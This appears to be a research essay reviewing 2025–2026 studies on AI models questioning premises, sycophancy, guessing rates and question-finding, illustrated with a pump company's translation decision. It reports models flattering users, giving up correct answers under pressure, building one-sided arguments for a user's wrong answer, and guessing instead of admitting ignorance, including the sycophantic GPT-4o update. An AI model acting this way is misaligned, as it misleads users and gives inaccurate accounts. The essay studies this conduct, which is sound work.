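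Once the models noticed a flaw, they usually identified it correctly and responded sensibly, so most of the room for improvement is in noticing. When the researchers removed details irrelevant to the flaw from 400 cases, the models' combined score for noticing, diagnosing and handling flaws rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Nonsense questions and longer reasoning

The highest published scores come from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms in plausible sentences. An example for the pump company might be "How does the manual's paper weight affect the pump's flow rate?" According to Arena, a site that compares models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 percent of the questions, Qwen 3.5 rejected 78 percent, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48 percent. Some models rejected only 2 percent. Developers have since replaced several of these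 models.

All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 percent. The grading also favours a blunt refusal over a reply that points out the problem and then tries to help. In the critique *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis reanalysed 8,000 of the replies and objects that the scores therefore mix how well a model spots nonsense with how it answers. The gap between 48 and 91 percent is probably too large for style alone to explain, but the scores don't show how often the top models would reject an odd question that made sense.

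Letting models reason for longer did not reliably improve their results on this test, and it made results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't reward models for doubting the problem. The results in *RPCBench* were more mixed. Models noticed more flaws as their reasoning grew from short to medium length, but the quality of their criticism peaked at a shorter length and dropped sharply for the longest reasoning. Harder cases may also prompt longer reasoning, which could explain some of this pattern, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the type of flaw and the length of the request.

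Models detect far more errors in programming tasks when told to look for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, planted misleading hints in programming tasks or deleted necessary details. GPT-4.1 reported 23 percent of the faults unprompted and 81 percent when told to check. For o4-mini, the figures were 12 and 71 percent. These rates cover only flawed tasks, so they don't show whether the instruction also caused needless objections on the scale that Wagner found. A good next experiment would give the strongest current models the same instruction and count their objections to sound tasks.

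Training can directly improve a model's ability to tell false premises from true ones, but the published gains are small. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on questions about images, some with false premises and some with true ones. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct verdicts and coherent reasoning. The share of the model's challenges that were justified rose from 84.0 to 86.2 percent, and the share of accepted questions that had true premises rose from 70.9 to 74.9 percent.

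### Resisting users and ignoring evidence

The model also has to know when to drop an objection. It should do so if the web manager replies that 9,000 customers opened the manual last month, but not if someone merely insists that everybody reads manuals. Training a model to resist users may make it worse at telling these replies apart.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a close link between sycophancy and in-context updating, their term for how models constantly revise their answers in light of new information in a conversation. They argue that when a model accepts a user's false claim, it is mostly misapplying this useful ability by giving the user's word more weight than it deserves.

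The researchers gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, and added a statement backing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the statement came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the one the source backed.

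Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please the user. The researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that only accuracy counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models feign agreement to please the user. Preference training could still be a cause, because training for approval could have created a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

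The researchers then compared how often each model accepted claims from users and from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 27 percent of the time, a difference of 6 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent, a difference of 20 points. On this test, Opus seems to have looked much less sycophantic than Sonnet mainly because it rarely adopted claims from either source.

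Attempts to reduce models' deference to users also reduced their use of trustworthy sources. The researchers used prompts that warned models about deferring to the user but didn't mention other sources. In two open models, they also tried steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activations. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the leading models and 0.90 in the open ones, where 1 would mean they always changed in proportion.

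To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and these models have billions of them. The researchers chose the 1,000 using only examples of sycophancy, and left out weights that mattered for ordinary answers. The models then deferred to users less, and their general abilities stayed about the same. But they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, including corrections that were right.

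When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only examples of deference to credible sources, about a third were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85 percent were the same. So sycophancy and deference to credible sources share only some of their weights, and it may be possible to change one behaviour without the other.

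### Attempts to separate pressure from evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried to do this through training. They distinguish between giving up a correct answer because a user objects and correcting a wrong answer because of new evidence. Before training, four small models gave in to bare objections 17 to 74 percent of the time and corrected themselves in response to evidence 54 to 64 percent of the time.

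Training models only to resist pressure often made them worse at responding to evidence. On a set of claims to check, this training made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 points less often, but also use evidence about 50 points less often. Training only on evidence could make models give in to pressure more often. On a set of mathematics questions, it made the same model correct itself 15 points more often when the evidence came as a reference note, but also give in to pressure 12 points more often.

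Training on both kinds of example worked better. In 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set, the models both resisted pressure more and used evidence more. On a set of questions about little-known people and things, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 47 points less often and corrected itself 14 to 20 points more often. The other seven combinations did not improve on at least one of the two measures. Three of them involved Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well before the training.

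The researchers also looked for the parts of each model that contributed most to the two behaviours. On one question set, between 32 and 45 of the 50 most important neurons for each behaviour were the same. They then tried steering, with and without first removing what the two behaviours' activation patterns had in common. In 5 of 36 settings, steering increased the use of evidence without making the model give in more, and removing the shared part first raised that number to 10. The gains were only a few points, and which settings worked depended on the model.

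*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) is more encouraging about selective control. It compared a wrong answer attributed to a "verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user claiming to be an expert. In seven of eight models, the "verified source" overturned between 45 and 88 percent of the trivia answers that the model had got right.

They then identified a direction in the models' activations for each kind of claim and removed one direction at a time. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 70 points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. Two other models showed a similar pattern. In a fourth model, the researchers could not separate the source's effect from a change in the model's general manner as an assistant.

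These numbers are compatible with the overlap that Shapira and colleagues found, because each removal also affected the other kind of claim somewhat, and because the models and methods differ. But controlling who influences a model doesn't yet make it able to tell good claims from bad ones. A model with its source direction removed might ignore a false web page, but it might also ignore the web manager's genuine statistics. The pump company needs a model that responds to the statistics because they are evidence, whoever supplies them.

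### Giving the model room to reconsider

Part of the trade-off may come from tests that cut models off before they can think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection contained no information, so a good model would keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Lee varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write before its final answer.

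| Qwen3-4B on general knowledge questions | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned (%) | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| Wrong answers corrected (%) | 12.3 | 43.2 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.3 | +5.7 |

When allowed longer replies, the model abandoned more of its right answers, but it corrected enough wrong ones that the objection helped overall. Qwen3-8B went from losing 2.6 points to gaining 3.8. A test that allows only short replies and counts only abandoned answers would miss most of the benefit.

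Whether an objection helps also depends on how often the model was right at first. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76 percent, which is above its initial accuracy of 66 percent. OLMo-2 7B had an initial accuracy of 76.6 percent on a science test, above its break-even point of 74.2 percent. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although a change that small could be due to chance.

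The same arithmetic applies to asking a model to reconsider every request it has accepted. Suppose a model accepts 100 requests, 95 of them sound, and then changes its judgments at Qwen3-4B's rates when asked to reconsider. It would catch about 2 of the 5 flawed requests and wrongly judge about 13 of the 95 sound ones to be flawed. Routine reconsideration helps only if flawed requests are common or the model rarely changes its judgment without good reason.

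Lee also trained a probe on the models' internal states, using only wrong answers, to distinguish the ones a model kept from the ones it corrected. When replies were short, this probe helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were long, it added nothing to what the model's own confidence already predicted. A model with no room to reason seems to have one general tendency to change its answers, whether right or wrong, while reasoning seems to let it treat the two differently.

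Steering did not separate the two tendencies. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective setting stopped the model from ever abandoning a right answer, but it also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Lee tested this setting in a format that allowed no reasoning, where the tendencies are hardest to separate. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Lee used only one wording for the objection. The results are a good reason to retest the trade-off with full replies, but they don't show that it disappears in leading models.

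*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found, in older models, that reasoning usually helps. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 38 percent of its right answers without step-by-step reasoning and 8 percent with it. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the share from 8 to 17 percent. Some models used their reasoning to defend the user's answer with faulty calculations or one-sided arguments, which would make the error harder for a reader to notice.

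Reasoning seems to help more in these experiments than on BullshitBench because the tasks differ. The multiple-choice questions are sound, so a model can reconsider its answer by working through the question again. More reasoning about a choice between two vendors would mostly produce a better comparison of the vendors.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Recognising that it doesn't know a fact is a simpler task for a model, and leading models vary widely in how well they do it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The firm argues that tests without this penalty encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. It also reports a guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer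 correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

In November 2026, the firm measured a guessing rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions gives about 18 wrong answers at a guessing rate of 59 percent and about one at a rate of 4 percent.

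A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list from Artificial Analysis, at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79 percent.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model decline questions it could answer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its guessing rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Astra was much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't, and this improvement came without the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found between resisting users and using good sources.

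However, the test asks the model about each missing fact directly. If asked, a model with a low guessing rate would probably say that it doesn't know how many customers read the manual. But when the team asks only which vendor to hire, the model first has to notice that the answer depends on that number, and the guessing rate doesn't measure whether it does.

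## Whether models can find questions nobody has asked

Noticing that a decision depends on a number nobody has mentioned is a small example of what researchers call problem-finding. Under the fourth view, people or a structured search through possible questions would do the problem-finding.

### Solving problems and finding them

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), an astronomer and two philosophers, argue in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that people are better than models at finding new questions. They use a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems. A well-structured problem, such as a set of equations to solve, has a clear goal, a defined method and an unambiguous test of success. When a problem is ill-structured, someone has to work out what it is before anyone can solve it. They grant that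 models are increasingly good at well-structured work, but argue that breakthroughs usually come from recognising that something doesn't fit existing ideas. Experienced researchers report that AI often falls short at this.

Choosing between two translation vendors is fairly well structured, while deciding whether the pump company has a translation problem at all is not.

Ting and colleagues also worry about how scientists decide which ideas deserve their time. If AI makes some projects need very few resources, researchers may drift towards them without deciding that they matter. And scientists who hand over all the problem-solving may lose the expertise they need to find problems. Ting and colleagues leave open whether AI will learn to find problems, and say only that removing people entirely would be premature. They rely on researchers' impressions and don't report a test.

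Wolf made a similar contrast when he told Fortune (2025) that mastering Go is impressive, but that inventing such a game is the bigger challenge. Asking the naive question about the manual is much less demanding, because plenty of people have asked whether customers read manuals, just not at this company. A model could fail every test of scientific originality and still be able to ask that question. But both tasks require the model to look beyond the options it is given.

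### Question-finding as a search

The opposing case is that a program can search for questions much as it searches for anything else. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, points out that a scientific literature contains tens of thousands of claims. Even 10,000 claims make about 50 million pairs, far more than any reader could compare. A program can search these pairs for tensions, such as contradictions between papers, and a language model then only has to phrase each tension as a question.

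*FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) automates the process differently, by making a model fill in a form for every question it proposes. The form has fields for definitions, assumptions, a mechanism, a contradiction, a decisive test, and what a failed test would change. If the pump company used such a form, "customers read the manual" would be an obvious entry under assumptions.

Mao tested the search idea with historical backtesting, in which a system reads only papers from before a past date and writes questions that nobody may change afterwards. A judging model then compares each question with the eight most similar later papers and decides whether later research answered the question, made progress on it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. The model also decides whether that research overturned the question's premise, which counts as a success for the question.

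The main comparison used papers on the atmospheres of distant planets, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. GPT-4.1, an older model, read a sample of abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions. A simple program looked for pairs of abstracts with conflicting claims about the same object, such as whether a planet's atmosphere contains a certain molecule. Either a fixed template or GPT-4.1 then turned each conflict into a question. As a baseline, Mao asked whether randomly chosen results would hold up. Each method produced 125 questions, and the table shows the percentage with each outcome.

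| Source of the questions | Later research engaged with them | Answered them | Overturned their premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96 | 15 | 0 |
| Program finds disagreements, template phrases them | 77 | 25 | 2 |
| Program finds disagreements, GPT-4.1 phrases them | 74 | 39 | 13 |
| Random results, template phrases them | 73 | 11 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 was good at predicting which topics astronomers would work on. But its questions were broad, and only 5 percent named a specific object. Later papers therefore rarely answered them, and the rate was statistically no better than the random baseline's. The same model did far better when the program had already found the disagreement.

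GPT-4.1's training data included many of the later papers, so Mao repeated the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. The papers used to grade the last set appeared after the model's training ended. Questions produced by combining the program and the model overturned a premise about 10 percent of the time both before and after that point. Of the 200 questions GPT-4.1 produced alone, 2 overturned a premise, both from the 2010 cutoff.

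The percentages are unreliable, because two people who independently labelled 90 of the questions chose the same outcome less than half the time. The combined method did keep its advantage in answered questions with three different judging models. Mao also tested only one prompt for the unaided model and says the results don't show that language models can't originate questions. A prompt that asked GPT-4.1 to look for contradictions might have narrowed the gap.

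A more basic limit for naive questions is that the program found disagreements already in print. If everyone assumes that customers read the manual, no two documents will disagree about it. A more elaborate system in the same study comes closer to what the pump company needs, because it also flags conclusions that rest on a single dataset. It flagged a finding that the planet HD 209458 b has unusually little water vapour, and generated the question of whether this was real or a product of the analysis. By 2025, three independent analyses had shown it was the latter. A similar system could list the evidence for each claim behind the translation plan, which would show that there was none for "customers read the manual".

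However, that system relied heavily on people. It produced only ten questions, using 37 claims that people had annotated and 16 links between claims that people had reviewed. Its first draft of the question about water vapour presupposed that the low figure was correct. A person who knew of the later research rewrote the question to cast doubt on the figure.

### Twenty questions about a research paper

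A language model working alone may do better if it can ask several questions and learn from the answers. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. They gave six models the research problems from 200 recent machine learning papers, but not the papers' solutions. Each model could ask up to 100 yes-or-no questions of another model that had the full paper. After every ten questions, the guessing model wrote its best guess at the paper's idea, and three judging models scored the guess from 1 to 10.

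The first ten questions raised scores by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and the next twenty by 0.2 to 0.8. After that, three models barely improved, two improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 continued to improve steadily. Thirty yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish 2³⁰, or about a billion, possibilities, so the number of questions wasn't the obstacle. Missing knowledge also explained little of GPT-5.4's lead over the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B. That lead was 2.54 points overall and 2.28 points on papers where both models could list the right idea among 30 guesses beforehand.

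Gao and colleagues looked for the weak point by having four models each propose a question in every round and letting one of the models choose which to ask. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's scores after 30 questions.

| How GPT-OSS-120B chose its questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Asked its own question | 4.16 |
| Chose among four of its own | 4.57 |
| Chose among proposals from four models | 5.20 |

Two other weaker models gained about as much from the shared proposals. Random picks from those proposals scored only 4.43, so choosing well also mattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a good question but often can't come up with one.

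That fits the weaker models better than the strongest. GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 points lower with the shared proposals than alone. It could have matched its solo score by always choosing its own question, so it must often have chosen worse ones. Strong models evidently have trouble recognising good questions too.

In another experiment, the models received a survey of 20 to 42 possible approaches, one of which was the paper's idea. They typically asked about that idea within their first three to six questions, and their final scores rose by up to 1.25 points, with the weaker models gaining most. This suggests that a company could help its model with ordinary work by giving it a standing list of basic questions, such as who will use the result and what happens if nobody does the task, and having it pick out the ones that matter. The list could include only questions that somebody has already thought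 of, but most naive questions are old ones that nobody has asked in a particular case.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that one paper's method used certain statistics, it spent dozens of questions guessing which ones and never asked whether the main idea lay elsewhere. A model that asks the pump company about delivery times, then references, then payment terms makes the same mistake. GPT-OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and kept jumping to new methods whether the last answer was yes or no. Games with about eight separate lines of inquiry tended to end best.

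The game is still easier than finding a question nobody has asked, because somebody has already solved the problem and the answering model has the solution. The researchers left out the newest models, which may have been trained on the papers.

### Looking where nobody has looked

Real investigators have no one to tell them whether they are getting closer to an answer. In Cang (2026), *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, each tried to work out an unknown equation by deciding for themselves what to measure. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposed equations and picked two new settings for the inputs. The true curve was smooth except for a tall, narrow peak that covered 7 percent of one input's range, and the starting data included no points from the peak.

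With 24 measurements at random points along that input, the chance of hitting the peak at least once is 1 − 0.93²⁴, or 82 percent. Sonnet hit it in 19 of 32 trials (59 percent) and GPT-6.1-Sol in one (3 percent). A simple rule of measuring the middle of the widest untested gap hit it in all 32.

The models did worse than chance because they followed a sensible strategy. Scientists often take their next measurement where their best current theories make different predictions, because the result will rule some of them out. But until someone measures the peak, an equation that includes it looks needlessly complicated, so the leading equations were all smooth. Their predictions agreed across the untested gap and differed slightly near zero. GPT-6.1-Sol followed this strategy more closely than Sonnet did and took 70 percent of its measurements at two values. Sonnet spread its measurements more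 widely but mostly chose whole numbers. It hit 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between whole numbers.

Methods that use disagreement among models to decide when to ask a question also miss questions about assumptions the models share. The product team could spend weeks refining its comparison of the two bids because its members disagree about them.

The models handled anomalies well once they found them. In a larger set of trials, Sonnet recovered the true equation all ten times it measured the peak at three or more points. This is encouraging for naive questions, since the answer "nobody reads it" would be a very obvious anomaly.

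The comparison favored the gap-filling rule, which concentrated on the input that hid the peak, while the models had three inputs to explore. The models also couldn't run code, and nobody told them to expect a narrow feature. All the trials used one artificial equation. Still, the rule's success supports the structured-search version of the fourth view, because a rule that covers untested ground can find something without anyone first suspecting it is there. For the pump company, a comparable rule would be to list every fact the plan depends on and check the ones nobody has checked.

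### Agents with whole research projects

Two studies gave agents much more freedom. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing hardware. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

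The agents did all the engineering themselves, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Another model reviewed the drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to rethink the experiments or start over.

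Kirgis and colleagues relate this to a known weakness of language models, "failing to question the premise of a request". This is only a suggestion, because the coauthors disagree about the cause, and some attribute the problem to poor reasoning or to the agents getting stuck on an early belief. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that a project should end. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them, so it provides little evidence about research in general. However, a different agent running GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions.

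The reviewing model objected to the hand-picked data, as the human experts later did, but it listed this among many minor points, and the agents gave it no special weight. So even when a model raises the right objection, it may have no effect if it appears in a long list of minor ones.

People chose the research questions in that study, whereas Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left the choice to an agent running GPT-6.1-Sol and reported all five runs. The instructions set only a broad area, societal problems that researchers can study with open data. The agent had to start from recent technologies, write at least a dozen questions and mark its first three ideas as obvious. It then had to discard any question whose answer followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. Each run produced a finished paper without research advice from people.

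The agent wrote 77 candidate questions across the five runs, and they overlapped heavily even though no run had access to the others. The same collection of satellite data appeared in all five lists of technologies and in four of the five finished papers. The first idea in every run was about heat. Mode collapse seems to affect the choice of research questions as well as the naming of trees. Fujimura thinks the procedure also contributed to the overlap, because few new technologies have both public outputs and public data to test them against.

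The agent's ideas changed greatly with the wording of its assigned research area. In earlier trial runs limited to computer science, it mostly studied computer systems. In one, 7 of its 15 ideas concerned compression, storage and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited how much storage the run could use. When Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 ideas concerned those problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. It still suggests that the agent takes its questions from topics its instructions mention. Asking a naive question may require challenging those instructions.

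Two reviewing models rated the finished papers as sound but not very original, with novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. Nineteen of 20 reviews described the study's main answer as partly predictable from its design. Fujimura did not calibrate the models' scores against human decisions.

### What the proofs of 2026 settle

AI has done far better in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists the main results of 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and in October with solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, with Anthropic's Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. According to *The fallout from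 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

These results show that models do more than repeat what they have read. But people had already posed the famous questions that AI answered. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem were on the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2000 list of seven prize problems. Wolf had expected such proofs, so they don't refute him. They also fit the distinction that Ting and colleagues draw, since proving a famous conjecture is a clear goal and a computer can check the proof.

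The disproof of Erdős's conjecture comes closest to a naive question, because AI showed that a great mathematician's belief was false. But Erdős had stated that belief and marked it as unproved. The product team has never stated its belief about the manual, so a model has no claim to disprove.

Still, solving problems and finding them are harder to separate than the fourth view suggests. To prove a difficult conjecture, a mathematician usually has to find smaller problems along the way, by thinking of intermediate statements that nobody has considered and deciding which are worth proving. A system that can do this thousands of times within one proof may also be able to do it outside a proof, if somebody gives it an incentive to.

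It is too early to say how many new ideas the proofs contain. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no person has read the whole Riemann proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". An earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a better place to look for new ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through it, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". If mathematicians find a concept in such a proof and use it to pose problems of their own, that would be strong evidence against the fourth view.

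### How judges score novelty

Outside mathematics, someone has to judge whether a question is new and worth asking, and researchers often leave this to a language model. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested whether such judges agree with experts. They reconstructed the research questions of 746 recent computer science papers, then gave models the earlier work behind each question and had them write five questions of their own.

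For 50 cases, two human experts and two judging models compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions and chose the less obvious one. The experts did not know which question came from GPT-5.5.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
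| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The models' preference for GPT-5.5's questions may come partly from the study's design. GPT-5.5 had five attempts for every question from the authors, and only its best one counted. If a judge gave random scores with no ties, the best of five would beat a single question five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question 82 percent of the time, which is about what chance would produce. The experts' verdict is stronger evidence, because they favoured the authors' single question even over GPT-5.5's best of five.

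The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to one of the earlier papers. Gemini could detect this when the researchers asked about it directly. It rated how closely each question stuck to one source on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55. A model judge asked only about novelty may therefore miss a fault it can detect, and more specific criteria could help.

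Checking one judging model against another is a poor way to tell whether their labels are reliable. In Mao's study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other at 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with a team of professional annotators was only 0.21, and the two sets of human labels agreed at 0.17. A researcher who compared only the models would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were.

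This weakens the evidence for Wang's question form. DeepSeek gave the form's questions 4.76 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the best alternative, and Gemini ranked the systems in the same order, but no human expert scored them. The scoring rules also give credit for a clear mechanism and a test that could prove the idea wrong, both of which the form requires. When Wang removed the form, the score fell to 0.92, which suggests that the judges' scores partly measured whether the model had filled in the form.

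Novelty is probably the wrong thing to reward in a naive question. Any competent judge would give "Does anyone read the manual?" a low score for originality, since people have asked it about many other manuals. Mao's measure of overturned premises is more suitable, because a plain question scores well if its answer shows that people were wrong. For ordinary work, a developer could similarly reward a question when nobody involved had checked the answer and the answer changed the decision.

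## Whether users and developers reward a model that questions them

A developer that trained a model to ask good naive questions would still have to keep its users. Users see the question before any benefit from it, so their reactions could lead the developer to train the habit out again. In 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how users' reactions had helped change one of its models for the worse.

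### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

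OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It 
published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. This account explains that reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

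An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 points above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point above a correction. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for the thumbs signal, the correction leads by 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.1 points. Shapira and colleagues showed that training then amplifies whichever reply leads.

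None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

Users who rate a response thumbs up or down, like the raters used in training, can't yet see whether a question helped. If the pump company learns a month later that nobody reads the manual, the rating from the original conversation won't change.

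Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let users choose among several personalities. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated the flattery and agreement in many models' replies to 60 opening messages and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have made models steadily more flattering, at least in their first replies.

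### How people rate agreeable and challenging models

The best-known experiments on users' preferences are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Three experiments with 2,405 people compared a model that endorsed a user's actions in a personal conflict to one that disapproved of them. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns.

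People who talked to the agreeable version rated its replies 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. They also trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more. After the conversation, they were 25 percent more convinced they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants described the agreeable version as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have known they were choosing flattery.

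However, the researchers left a neutral version out of the experiments because people often took neutral replies as agreement. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving model in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That is far harsher than asking who reads a manual, yet it lowered users' willingness to return by only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A question that passes no judgment might therefore lower it very little.

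*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version. In the study, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem, using three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed impartial and one questioned their reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the affirming one. The reported test statistic implies that the other 227 people split 125 to 102 between the remaining two versions, so at least a fifth of all participants preferred the one that questioned them.

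When giving their reasons, people who chose the affirming version were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning most of them to one of the three versions for 12 conversations. People consistently found the affirming version more helpful and felt more understood by it, but those assigned to it ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). People assigned to the challenging version were not significantly more likely to drop out, but they were paid to stay, so this is weak evidence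 that ordinary customers would keep using it.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to solve the problem, because most people pick the affirming one. That seems right for personal advice, but a company choosing a default for its staff is different, because the person who sets the style need not be the one the model questions.

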